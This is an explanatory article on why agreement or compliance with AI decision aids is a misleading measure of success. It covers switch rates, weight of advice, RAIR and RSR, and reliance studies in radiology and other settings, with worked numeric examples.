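# Why Compliance with AI Recommendations Is a Misleading Measure of Success

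## Ways to score a person who decides with AI advice

An AI decision aid is software that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors use such aids to read scans, lenders to assess applicants and programmers to write code, and chat assistants now give advice on almost anything. How well the arrangement works depends on both the accuracy of the software and what the person does with its advice. Researchers and product teams commonly score the person's use of advice by measuring compliance, which means following the recommendation whether or not it is correct, or by asking people how much they trust the system. Other measures compare the person's decision with the right answer.

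At a hospital in Leipzig, Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, gave three residents (doctors still in training) 1,672 sets of X-rays of injured children. For each set, the resident read the medical history, looked at the images and recorded whether there was a fracture and where. The resident then saw the output of RBFracture, a commercial program that draws a rectangle around each suspected fracture, and assessed the images again without being able to change the first answer.

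Suppose one of these residents looks at a child's foot and records no fracture. The program draws a rectangle around the growth zone at the base of the little toe's metatarsal, a spot where it often raised false alarms in Leipzig. The resident reconsiders and records a fracture. Specialists later establish that there was none. The final decision matches the program's, so it counts as an agreement. It also counts as a switch, because the resident first disagreed with the program and then adopted its answer. If the resident rates their trust in the program as six out of seven on a questionnaire, reported trust is high. The final decision is wrong, so it scores badly on accuracy. If the specialists had found a fracture, only the accuracy score would change.

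In Leipzig, the residents corrected a wrong diagnosis with the program's help in 4.1% of cases and gave up a right one in 1.5%.

### Recording the person's own answer

The Leipzig procedure follows a template from psychology, the judge-advisor system, which *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* traces to Sniezek and Buckley. A "judge" answers a question, sees an "advisor's" answer and then answers again. The advisor was originally another person. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisors, uses a typical modern version, in which participants make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence, read the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then do both again. A researcher can compare the two answers to see whether the person's judgment changed and in which direction.

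Some experimenters simplify the design to save time. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw advice only when it contradicted their first answer. Confirming advice seemed unnecessary because none of the ten students in a preliminary test had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. Leaving it out changes the situation slightly, since participants knew that any advice they received would disagree with them.

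Other designs, and many working tools, put the advice on the screen from the start. Radiologists call software a "second reader" if they finish a reading before consulting it, and a "concurrent reader" if its marks are there from the beginning. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*, a paper on lung-cancer screening, explains that concurrent reading is attractive because it spares the radiologist one of two rounds of reading. But nobody records what the radiologist would have said alone. When the final answer matches the software's, the software may have changed the radiologist's mind, or the radiologist may have reached the same answer independently.

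*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used the sequential design and four used the concurrent design (some used both). The sequential design is probably less common elsewhere, because the review included only studies that measured how appropriate people's reliance was, and several of the usual measures require an answer from the person before they see the advice.

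Asking people for their own answer first also changes how they treat the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags together with the image, and the other eight saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group marked it as present 71% of the time and the second group 65%, though with groups this small, chance could explain some of the gap. After seeing the flags, the second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that had differed from the AI's.

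Trying the task first had the opposite effect in a chatbot experiment. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that invite a wrong first guess, and let some of them open prepared ChatGPT prompts. People who could try each puzzle before help became available opened 1.33 prompts on average and got 67% of the final answers right, compared with 0.63 prompts and 49% for people who had help from the start. The difference from the radiologists may be due to how the advice arrived. The flags appeared on the X-rays unasked, whereas people had to click to see ChatGPT's answers, which were always correct in this experiment. Someone who has just struggled with a puzzle has a reason to click for help, while an expert who has just finished a diagnosis may see no need to revisit it. Whatever the reason, compliance measured under one design is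 a poor guide to compliance under the other.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the broadest of the compliance measures:

$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI's recommendation}}{\text{all final decisions}}$$

The switch rate leaves out every case in which person and AI agreed to begin with:

$$\text{switch rate} = \frac{\text{initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer}}{\text{all initial disagreements}}$$

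He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) used both measures in *Knowing About Knowing*, calling them "agreement fraction" and "switch fraction". In their experiment, 249 people answered logic questions before and after seeing an AI's choice. Clinical studies also report agreement. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, radiologists at three levels of experience agreed with the AI on 81% to 84% of readings.

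Agreement and switch rates can differ widely. Fogliato's radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags ended up agreeing with it on 89% of findings. They changed fewer than 1% of their answers after seeing the flags, so their agreement must have been within a percentage point of 89% beforehand. Their switch rate was about 5%. Most findings were absent from most dogs, so a competent radiologist and a competent program would agree on nearly all of them without either influencing the other.

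In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 images of the ear, first alone and then with a program's diagnosis on the screen. Their first diagnosis differed from the program's in 499 of 1,300 readings, and in 395 of those the later diagnosis matched it, a switch rate of 79%. But the two sessions were three months apart, and in 33 readings a clinician who had first agreed with the program on the correct diagnosis gave a wrong one the second time. The program is unlikely to have caused those changes. Clinicians vary from one session to the next, so some of the 395 switches might also have happened without the advice.

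Both rates suit questions with a fixed set of answers. For numerical estimates, psychologists use the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight of advice is how far a person moves toward the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that two cities lie 400 km apart, hears 500 and settles on 430 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would mean dividing by zero when someone ignores the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data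 sets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Even 48% is slightly less than halfway, although the average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than a single one.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice in the example had been 402 km and the final answer 410, the weight would be 5. An average weight can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean, but repeats an older warning that there may not be anyone who habitually moves three-tenths of the way toward the advice, because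 a mixture of strategies, such as ignoring most advice and adopting some of it outright, would produce the same number.

### Acceptance, overrides and alarms

Companies and hospitals keep simpler counts. The acceptance rate, a common measure for coding tools, is the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. The override rate is the share of recommendations or alerts that users reject. Software can log both without asking for the user's own answer. Papers use these names inconsistently, so it helps to check the denominator. Yi and colleagues, for example, call their 79% an acceptance rate, but it is a switch rate because they counted only readings in which the clinician and the program initially disagreed.

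"Compliance" has an older and narrower meaning in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) explain that an operator complies with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by taking its silence to mean that all is well. Researchers distinguish the two because false alarms reduce compliance, while missed hazards reduce reliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* still uses "compliance" this way, for drivers who respond to a collision warning.

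The narrow sense of compliance is also useful outside cockpits and cars. In Fogliato's study, the AI flagged 11% of findings. The radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present (compliance, in alarm terms) and left 93% of the unflagged ones blank (reliance on the absence of a flag). Their overall agreement of 91% therefore consists mostly of findings that neither they nor the AI marked. The broad sense of compliance, which is the usual one for AI advice, combines both kinds of agreement in one number.

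Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires knowing the correct answer. Over-reliance usually means following wrong advice, and under-reliance usually means rejecting right advice. In the ear study, 16 of the 395 switches ended in a wrong diagnosis, so they count as over-reliance. Finer measures, such as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), also depend on who was right at the start.

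### Trust and reliance

Reported trust differs from all these counts because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Researchers can measure reliance from a record of decisions, but they have to ask people about trust. He and colleagues use a definition from the automation researchers Lee and See, in which trust is roughly the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They measured it with parts of the Trust in Automation questionnaire that cover a person's general readiness to trust and their trust in the specific system.

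Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list other possible reasons for relying on a system, such as saving time, reducing workload or finding out what the system can do. Drnec and colleagues cite operators who reported high trust in an automated system but chose manual control, and others who reported low trust but relied on a poor system, particularly when busy. Some researchers therefore measure both trust and reliance. For instance, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how different forms of AI feedback affected radiographers' trust and how often they switched decisions. Calibration, the match between people's trust and the system's accuracy, is a separate matter.

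### Why teams measure compliance and trust

The measures make very different demands on whoever collects them.

| Measure | Needs the person's first answer | Needs the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | No | No |
| Acceptance rate, override rate | No | No |
| Reported trust | No | No |
| Switch rate | Yes | No |
| Weight of advice | Yes | No |
| Over-reliance, under-reliance | No | Yes |

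Correct answers take a lot of work to establish. In Leipzig, Ziegner and colleagues used the findings of two paediatric radiologists with more than ten years' experience, later X-rays, records of the children's further treatment and, where surgeons had operated, what the surgeons saw. The team dropped fourteen cases that were still uncertain. In Fogliato's study of dogs, between 10 and 13 radiologists had labelled every image independently, but their agreement was weak (0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Much of what chat assistants do may have no correct answer. Raees and Papangelis note that this is often true of generative AI output, and Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar point about life choices, creative work and ethical judgments.

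An agreement or acceptance rate avoids this problem. The software already records what it recommended and what the user did, so the rate is available the same day, for every user, at almost no cost. A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes. Drnec and colleagues also give a scientific reason for counting behaviour, which is that anyone can observe it without having to infer a state of mind.

Whether people take advice also matters in practice, since unused advice helps nobody. The program in the ear study identified the main diagnosis correctly in 95% of images. Junior residents got 54% right alone and 87% when shown the program's diagnosis, a gain they could hardly have made while ignoring it. In Leipzig the fracture program on its own caught 92% of the cases with a fracture, but it raised more false alarms than the residents did. The residents caught 87% with its rectangles on the screen,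 so they must have rejected some correct advice.

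## How agreement can rise while decisions get worse

People who comply more with AI recommendations may be accepting more good advice, more bad advice or both, so a rise in compliance can look like progress even when decisions have not improved. An invented example with round numbers shows how far agreement and accuracy can diverge.

### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose that a doctor examines 100 X-rays and records for each one whether there is a fracture. The doctor then sees a program's answer and may change the first one. Alone, the doctor is right in 70 cases and the program in 80:

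| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 60 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the doctor and the program give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree at the start in 70 cases and disagree in 30. If the doctor always keeps an answer that matches the program's, only the 30 disputed cases can change.

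Let *a* be the share of the program's 20 right corrections that the doctor accepts. Let *s* be the share of the doctor's own 10 right answers that survive the program's disagreement. (Researchers know these shares as RAIR and RSR.) The final decision is right in the 60 cases where both were right, in the 20*a* cases where the doctor accepts a right correction, and in the 10*s* cases where the doctor rightly holds firm:

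$$\text{accuracy} = 0.60 + 0.20a + 0.10s$$

The final decision matches the program's in the 70 cases of initial agreement and in every case where the doctor switches, rightly or wrongly:

$$\text{agreement} = 0.70 + 0.20a + 0.10(1 - s)$$

Accepting right corrections raises both accuracy and agreement. But *s* enters the two formulas with opposite signs, so a doctor who keeps a right answer against wrong advice raises accuracy and lowers agreement. In counts, accuracy is 70 plus the switches to a right answer minus the switches to a wrong one, while agreement is 70 plus all the switches.

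| What the doctor does | *a* | *s* | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 0 | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Makes 15 good switches and no bad ones | 0.75 | 1 | 85% | 85% |
| Makes 5 good switches and 10 bad ones | 0.25 | 0 | 85% | 65% |
| Accepts all good advice and no bad advice | 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Always follows the program | 1 | 0 | 100% | 80% |

Suppose a person judges 100 cases, gets 70 right, and then sees an AI's answers. The two disagree on 30 cases, of which the AI is right in 20 and the person in 10. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 30, agreement rises from 70% to 85%, but accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 85%, depending on which answers the person changes. Switching in only the 20 cases where the AI is right brings both agreement and accuracy to 90%. Switching in all 30 brings agreement to 100%, but accuracy is then only 80%.

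Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls when the doctor is far from either extreme. A doctor who accepts ten right corrections and no wrong ones scores 80% on both measures. Suppose the hospital then installs a more insistent display, and the doctor accepts twelve right corrections and eight wrong ones. A team that tracked only agreement would call the new display a success because agreement rose to 90%, even though accuracy fell to 74%.

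### When more compliance means better decisions

Compliance works best as a measure when the doctor cannot tell good advice from bad. Such a doctor switches equally often whether the program is right or wrong. The program is right in 20 of the 30 disputed cases, so every three switches bring, on average, two good changes and one bad one, a net gain of one correct answer. As agreement rises from 70% to 100%, accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, so this doctor would do best to follow the program every time.

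If the program were the weaker party, with 10 cases that only it got right and 20 that only the doctor got right, the same three switches would lose one correct answer. Each extra switch changes the number of correct answers, on average, by

$$\frac{\text{only AI right} - \text{only person right}}{\text{only AI right} + \text{only person right}}$$

The top line equals the AI's overall accuracy minus the person's, because the cases that both get right cancel out. So for someone who switches blindly on yes-or-no questions, more compliance helps whenever the AI is more accurate than they are.

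Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment that came close to this best case. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. Some people saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical data, written explanations, or both. Agreement rose from 65% with the plainest display to 74% with the fullest, and accuracy rose from 62% to 67%. With the fullest display, people followed right advice more often (77% of the time, up from 68%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35%, down from 44%), although the second change may be due to chance. The fuller display made people more compliant without making them better at spotting errors, and their decisions still improved because the AI was usually right. They would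 have reached 75% accuracy by following it every time, and people in such experiments commonly fall short of the AI's own accuracy.

Real disputes can look much like the invented ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten data sets with over 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI disagreed and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People accepted 34% of its right corrections and kept their own right answers 80% of the time when it wrongly disagreed. By the arithmetic above, they gained about seven correct decisions per hundred from the advice and lost between two and three. Accepting all of it would have gained them 21 and lost them 13, a better net result.

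Berger and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a second person, deciding without AI advice, settled each disagreement between the first person and the AI. The second person sided with the AI far more often than people who received AI advice did, both when it was right (71% of the time) and when it was wrong (53%). Accuracy was higher than with ordinary advice in all ten data sets.

The balance differs from task to task, however. In one data set, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so accepting more advice would have helped almost regardless of which advice people accepted. In another, on whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so switching to the AI's answer indiscriminately would have made people less accurate.

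Raees and Papangelis would not call blind acceptance appropriate reliance even when it improves accuracy, because such users are merely complying with the system. The distinction is only a matter of terminology to someone who cares just about current accuracy, but it has practical importance if the AI's advantage might not last, because people who cannot recognise bad advice have no protection when it becomes more common.

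Compliance is therefore a reasonable proxy for decision quality if four conditions hold. The AI must be more accurate than its users on the cases they dispute, and the users must not adopt mainly its mistaken recommendations, as the doctor with the insistent display did. Mistakes in either direction must be about equally harmful. The cases, the users and the AI must also stay similar over time, so that a rise in agreement reflects people changing their minds. A team can test the first two conditions by establishing the correct answers for only a sample of disputed cases.

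### The range of accuracy behind an agreement rate

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the relation between agreement and accuracy for any yes-or-no task in which the AI does better than chance. They assume that the person sees the advice from the start. Each decision then falls into one of four groups: the person follows right advice, follows wrong advice, overrides right advice or overrides wrong advice. If *p* is the AI's accuracy and *A* is the agreement rate (they call it adherence), final accuracy must lie within these limits:

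$$|A + p - 1| \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - |A - p|$$

Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases and a person follows its advice in 70. If the person overrides the AI only in the 30 cases where it is wrong, every decision is right. If the person instead overrides it in 30 cases where it is right, they accept the AI's 30 mistakes and add 30 more, so only 40% of decisions are right.

Perfect accuracy is possible only when the agreement rate equals the AI's accuracy. Too little agreement can also make it impossible to improve on the AI. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who follows less than 80% of its advice will be right less than 90% of the time. That person overrides more than 20 recommendations in every 100, but only ten are wrong, so the overrides introduce more errors than they correct.

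People who override at random can expect an accuracy of

$$Ap + (1 - A)(1 - p)$$

which rises in a straight line with agreement. In the used-car experiment, this line predicts that nine extra points of agreement should bring between four and five points of accuracy. Mishra and colleagues observed five.

Accuracy alone can mislead too, as Schoeffer and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. People using an AI that is right 70% of the time start out agreeing with it in 50% of cases and deciding correctly in 50%. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first, agreement drops to 30%, and all the advice people still follow is right. With the second, agreement rises to 90%, and every remaining override is a mistake. The same gain in accuracy can therefore come from recognising some of the good advice or just from overriding the AI less often.

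To separate such cases, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, *Q*, for the quality of reliance. It runs from 0, for the lowest accuracy possible at a given agreement rate, to 1, for the highest. They recommend it for comparing studies, but the score for overriding the AI at random changes with the agreement rate. With a 70%-accurate AI, random overriding gives a *Q* of 0.5 at 50% agreement and 0.3 at 70% agreement. Two groups that are equally unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones can therefore get different scores, so *Q* is safest for comparing groups that follow the same AI about equally often.

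In small samples, a person can also outperform the AI by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if seven of the AI's ten recommendations are right and a person follows seven of the ten at random, the person has an 18% chance of doing better than the AI.

### Agreement that existed before any advice

For the doctor who agrees with an 80%-accurate program 85% of the time, the general limits allow an accuracy of up to 95%, rather than the 85% in the table. The limits are higher because Schoeffer and colleagues allow a person to override any mistake the AI makes, while this doctor sees no reason to override the program in the ten cases they both get wrong.

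The doctor example also shows why it matters to know the first answer. A doctor who ignores the program still rejects 10 of its 20 wrong recommendations (50%) and 20 of its 80 right ones (25%). The difference comes only from the doctor's knowledge of fractures, but without the first answers it looks like some skill at judging advice.

The agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases, because it includes those where doctor and program agreed from the start. Adding 100 easy X-rays that both read correctly would raise the rate from 85% to 92.5%, even if the doctor changed no additional answers. To avoid this problem, He and colleagues also reported accuracy on only the cases with initial disagreement. On the 30 disputed X-rays, the doctor would score 33% by ignoring the program, 67% by always following it and 100% by following it only when it was right.

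The example assumes that confirmation has no effect on the doctor, which may be too optimistic. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with help from more than one AI. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt correct advice more often, 64.5% of the time. The doctor has only one adviser, but may still not recheck an answer that it has confirmed.

An AI's agreement with a person is especially weak evidence that the person is right when both rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even though the two overlap. For example, a physician might reach a diagnosis from a test result, see the AI reach it from the same result, and count the evidence twice. In the model, this error can be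 large enough that an informative AI makes the person's decisions worse.

### More than two possible answers

When the question is which of several diseases a patient has, the doctor and the program can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose they disagree in all ten cases that both get wrong. The number of disputes then rises from 30 to 40, and in ten of them, switching to the program's answer replaces one wrong diagnosis with another, which raises agreement without changing accuracy. A doctor who cannot tell good advice from bad must now make four extra switches, on average, to gain one correct diagnosis.

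Rejecting bad advice is also no longer enough, because the person still has to find the right answer among those that remain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of choice with 416 raters and 3,957 questions of the kind that arise in overseeing AI systems. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, in random order, each with a short rationale. When the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one on a set of questions about deception by AI models, and 16% on a set about values.

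Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully carry over to tasks with more than two options. In those tasks, researchers have to look at the individual decisions to work out how often people followed or overrode good and bad advice, because the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy are enough to work this out only when there are two options.

### Unequal costs of error

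A missed fracture and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, even if one does more harm. Suppose the doctor raises a false alarm in each of the 20 cases where only the program is right, and the program misses a fracture in each of the 10 where only the doctor is right. Always following the program would remove 20 false alarms and add 10 missed fractures. Accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%, but if a missed fracture does more than twice the harm of a false alarm, the doctor would do better to ignore the program altogether.

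Averages can hide this kind of exchange. One of the test sets that Shi and colleagues used asks whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Raters without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. With two forms of AI help they recognised 81.2% and 84.9%, while they got better at recognising safe plans. Someone who uses human reviewers to stop dangerous actions might refuse that trade at almost any level of overall accuracy. (The comparison is observational, so something other than the help may have contributed.)

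Schoeffer and colleagues suggest replacing accuracy with an F-score, a standard machine-learning measure that, in their version, can weight following wrong advice differently from overriding right advice. That doesn't solve the doctor's problem, because following wrong advice can mean either missing a fracture or raising a false alarm. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) instead adds up the losses from wrong decisions, which can differ by type of error, and the effort of dealing with advice that contradicts the person's own view. Bad advice therefore adds to the total even when the doctor rightly rejects it.

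### What stronger AI changes

Suppose a new version of the program is right in 95 of the 100 cases and the doctor, as before, in 70. Both are right in 68, only the program in 27, only the doctor in 2, and neither in 3. A doctor who switches in all 29 disputes gains a net 25 correct answers. If the doctor ends up agreeing with the program in 85 cases, the doctor's accuracy must be between 80% and 84%. A doctor who switches only when the program is right gets 97 cases right, just two more than one who always complies. So a stronger AI makes compliance a better proxy for ordinary accuracy.

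Always complying also weakens the reason for having a person decide, because that person adds nothing to the AI's answers. Amin and colleagues conclude that if people don't get better at using AI, a sufficiently capable system will eventually do better alone. The doctor can improve on the program's answers only in the two cases that the doctor alone gets right, and rejecting the program's advice in those cases would lower agreement from 100% to 98%.

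If each of those two mistakes does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one, full compliance prevents 27 units of harm and causes 40. *AI Mismatches* (2025) proposes that designers plot the severity of errors against their frequency, and allows that rare but severe errors might be acceptable. That depends on the stakes, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

People are also bad at catching rare mistakes. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of human-factors research in which observers detect a smaller share of signals as they become rarer, and operators check a machine less as it fails less often. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing research may make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may therefore struggle to see.

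Even a stronger AI won't necessarily be right in most of its disagreements with people, because people bring it harder questions. On the questions that Shi and colleagues collected, the AI (a Claude Sonnet model) alone was right in 15.5% of cases, and the majority of three unaided raters alone was right in 12.7%. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that models often get wrong, so these figures reflect the sort of work for which an organisation might want a human check rather than everyday use. With the three-candidate help, raters' accuracy on questions that the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

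The kind of case can also change after people have formed a habit of following the AI. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with AI advice. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time during the first 20 trials and 20% during the last ten. People were slow to stop following the advice after the change. The share of good final moves fell from 70% just before it to 21% in the next five trials, then recovered to 33% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop.

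Few real systems get worse so abruptly, but an organisation can cause a similar shift by the way it assigns work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a system gave people the 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI answered only 46 of them correctly, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Someone who had learned how far to trust the AI from the full set of questions would have trusted it too much on these.

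*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested rules for combining human and AI forecasts on topics the rules had not covered, and found that the relation between the two sets of forecasts could change with the topic in ways that are hard to anticipate. People's accuracy can change too. As the fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gained experience, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the leading forms of help that included the AI's own judgments and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

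## Measures of appropriate reliance

The doctor's final accuracy in the X-ray example depended on two shares, RAIR and RSR. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the pair as a general measure of reliance. They say earlier research mostly tried to maximise how much advice people follow. That goal makes sense if the advice is perfect. It also suits a company that uses AI advice to sell things and doesn't want to help customers tell good advice from bad.

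### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The measure uses only cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the AI was right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{person first wrong, AI right, person switches to the AI's answer}}{\text{person first wrong, AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right:

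$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{person first right, AI wrong, person keeps the right answer}}{\text{person first right, AI wrong}}$$

Neither RAIR nor RSR means much alone. Someone who always follows the AI has a perfect RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. On a yes-or-no question, a person who switches to the AI's answer at random in 30% of disagreements will have, on average, a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. The two add up to 1 on average at any rate of random switching, so only a sum above 1 is a sign that the person can tell right advice from wrong.

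This check can change how we interpret a result. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on people judging whether hotel reviews were fake, and those who saw plain advice had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. Blind switching would have produced almost the same numbers, although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. People in Berger and colleagues' ten data sets did a little better, with a RAIR of 34% and an RSR of 80%.

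*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, divides the share of right advice that people accept by the share of wrong advice they accept. Blind switching gives a ratio of 1. But the ratio favours caution. A doctor who accepts 10% of the program's right corrections and 2% of its wrong ones scores 5, and would get about 72 of the 100 X-rays right. A doctor who accepts 80% and 20% scores only 4, but would get 84 right.

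Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because it is impossible to tell whose judgment the person relied on. They also see an ethical difference between a person who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice and one who would have been wrong anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses RAIR and RSR to study how a biased AI affects people's reliance, also excludes cases of initial agreement.

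### Three ways to label the same decision

Not everyone who writes about appropriate reliance counts the same things. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis found three views. The traditional view looks only at the advice and the final decision. The appropriateness view is that of Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view, which comes from research on how technology can dominate its users, asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Each view labels the eight possible combinations of right and wrong differently:

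| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
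| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The labels change the results. Suppose the doctor switches at random in half of the 30 disputed X-rays, and so adopts 5 of the program's 10 wrong corrections. On the traditional view, the doctor follows wrong advice in 15 of the 20 cases where the program is wrong, an over-reliance of 75%, because the count includes the ten cases that both got wrong at the start. On the appropriateness view, over-reliance is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 5 out of 30, or 17%. A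 reader who compares over-reliance across papers without checking the denominator could easily mistake the same behavior for three different levels of reliance.

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The most common objective measure is still the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 studies report. Thirteen report over-reliance but only eight report under-reliance, an imbalance that Raees and Papangelis criticise. Ten use RAIR, nine use RSR, eight report the agreement rate and eight report the switch rate. Twenty studies add subjective measures, such as confidence or trust.

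Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and excluded, among others, experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The 22 studies that remained took the most care to measure appropriate reliance. Even so, 20 of them used novices, mostly paid online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Nearly all scored each decision separately, although people's reliance may change as they get to know a system.

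### Reliance patterns in clinical studies

Some of the newest work keeps all eight combinations, under the name "reliance patterns". *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses them to work out when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance or synergy.

If the final answer never changes when the person and the AI agree, the person outperforms the AI only when right overrides outnumber wrong ones, and improves on their own first answers only when good switches outnumber bad ones. Complementary performance then occurs exactly when both conditions hold. In the X-ray example, a doctor with a RAIR of 0.5 can at best equal the program, because even with a perfect RSR, ten wrong overrides cancel ten right ones.

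The researchers then counted the patterns in seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and decided again. Their counts also yield RAIR and RSR:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
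| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The advice made clinicians more accurate in all seven, but they outperformed the AI only in the last three. In the other four, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones. On the knee scans, for instance, radiologists overrode the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

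In the studies behind the four failures, clinicians kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of their disagreements with the AI, and too often did so when the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts suggest the opposite.

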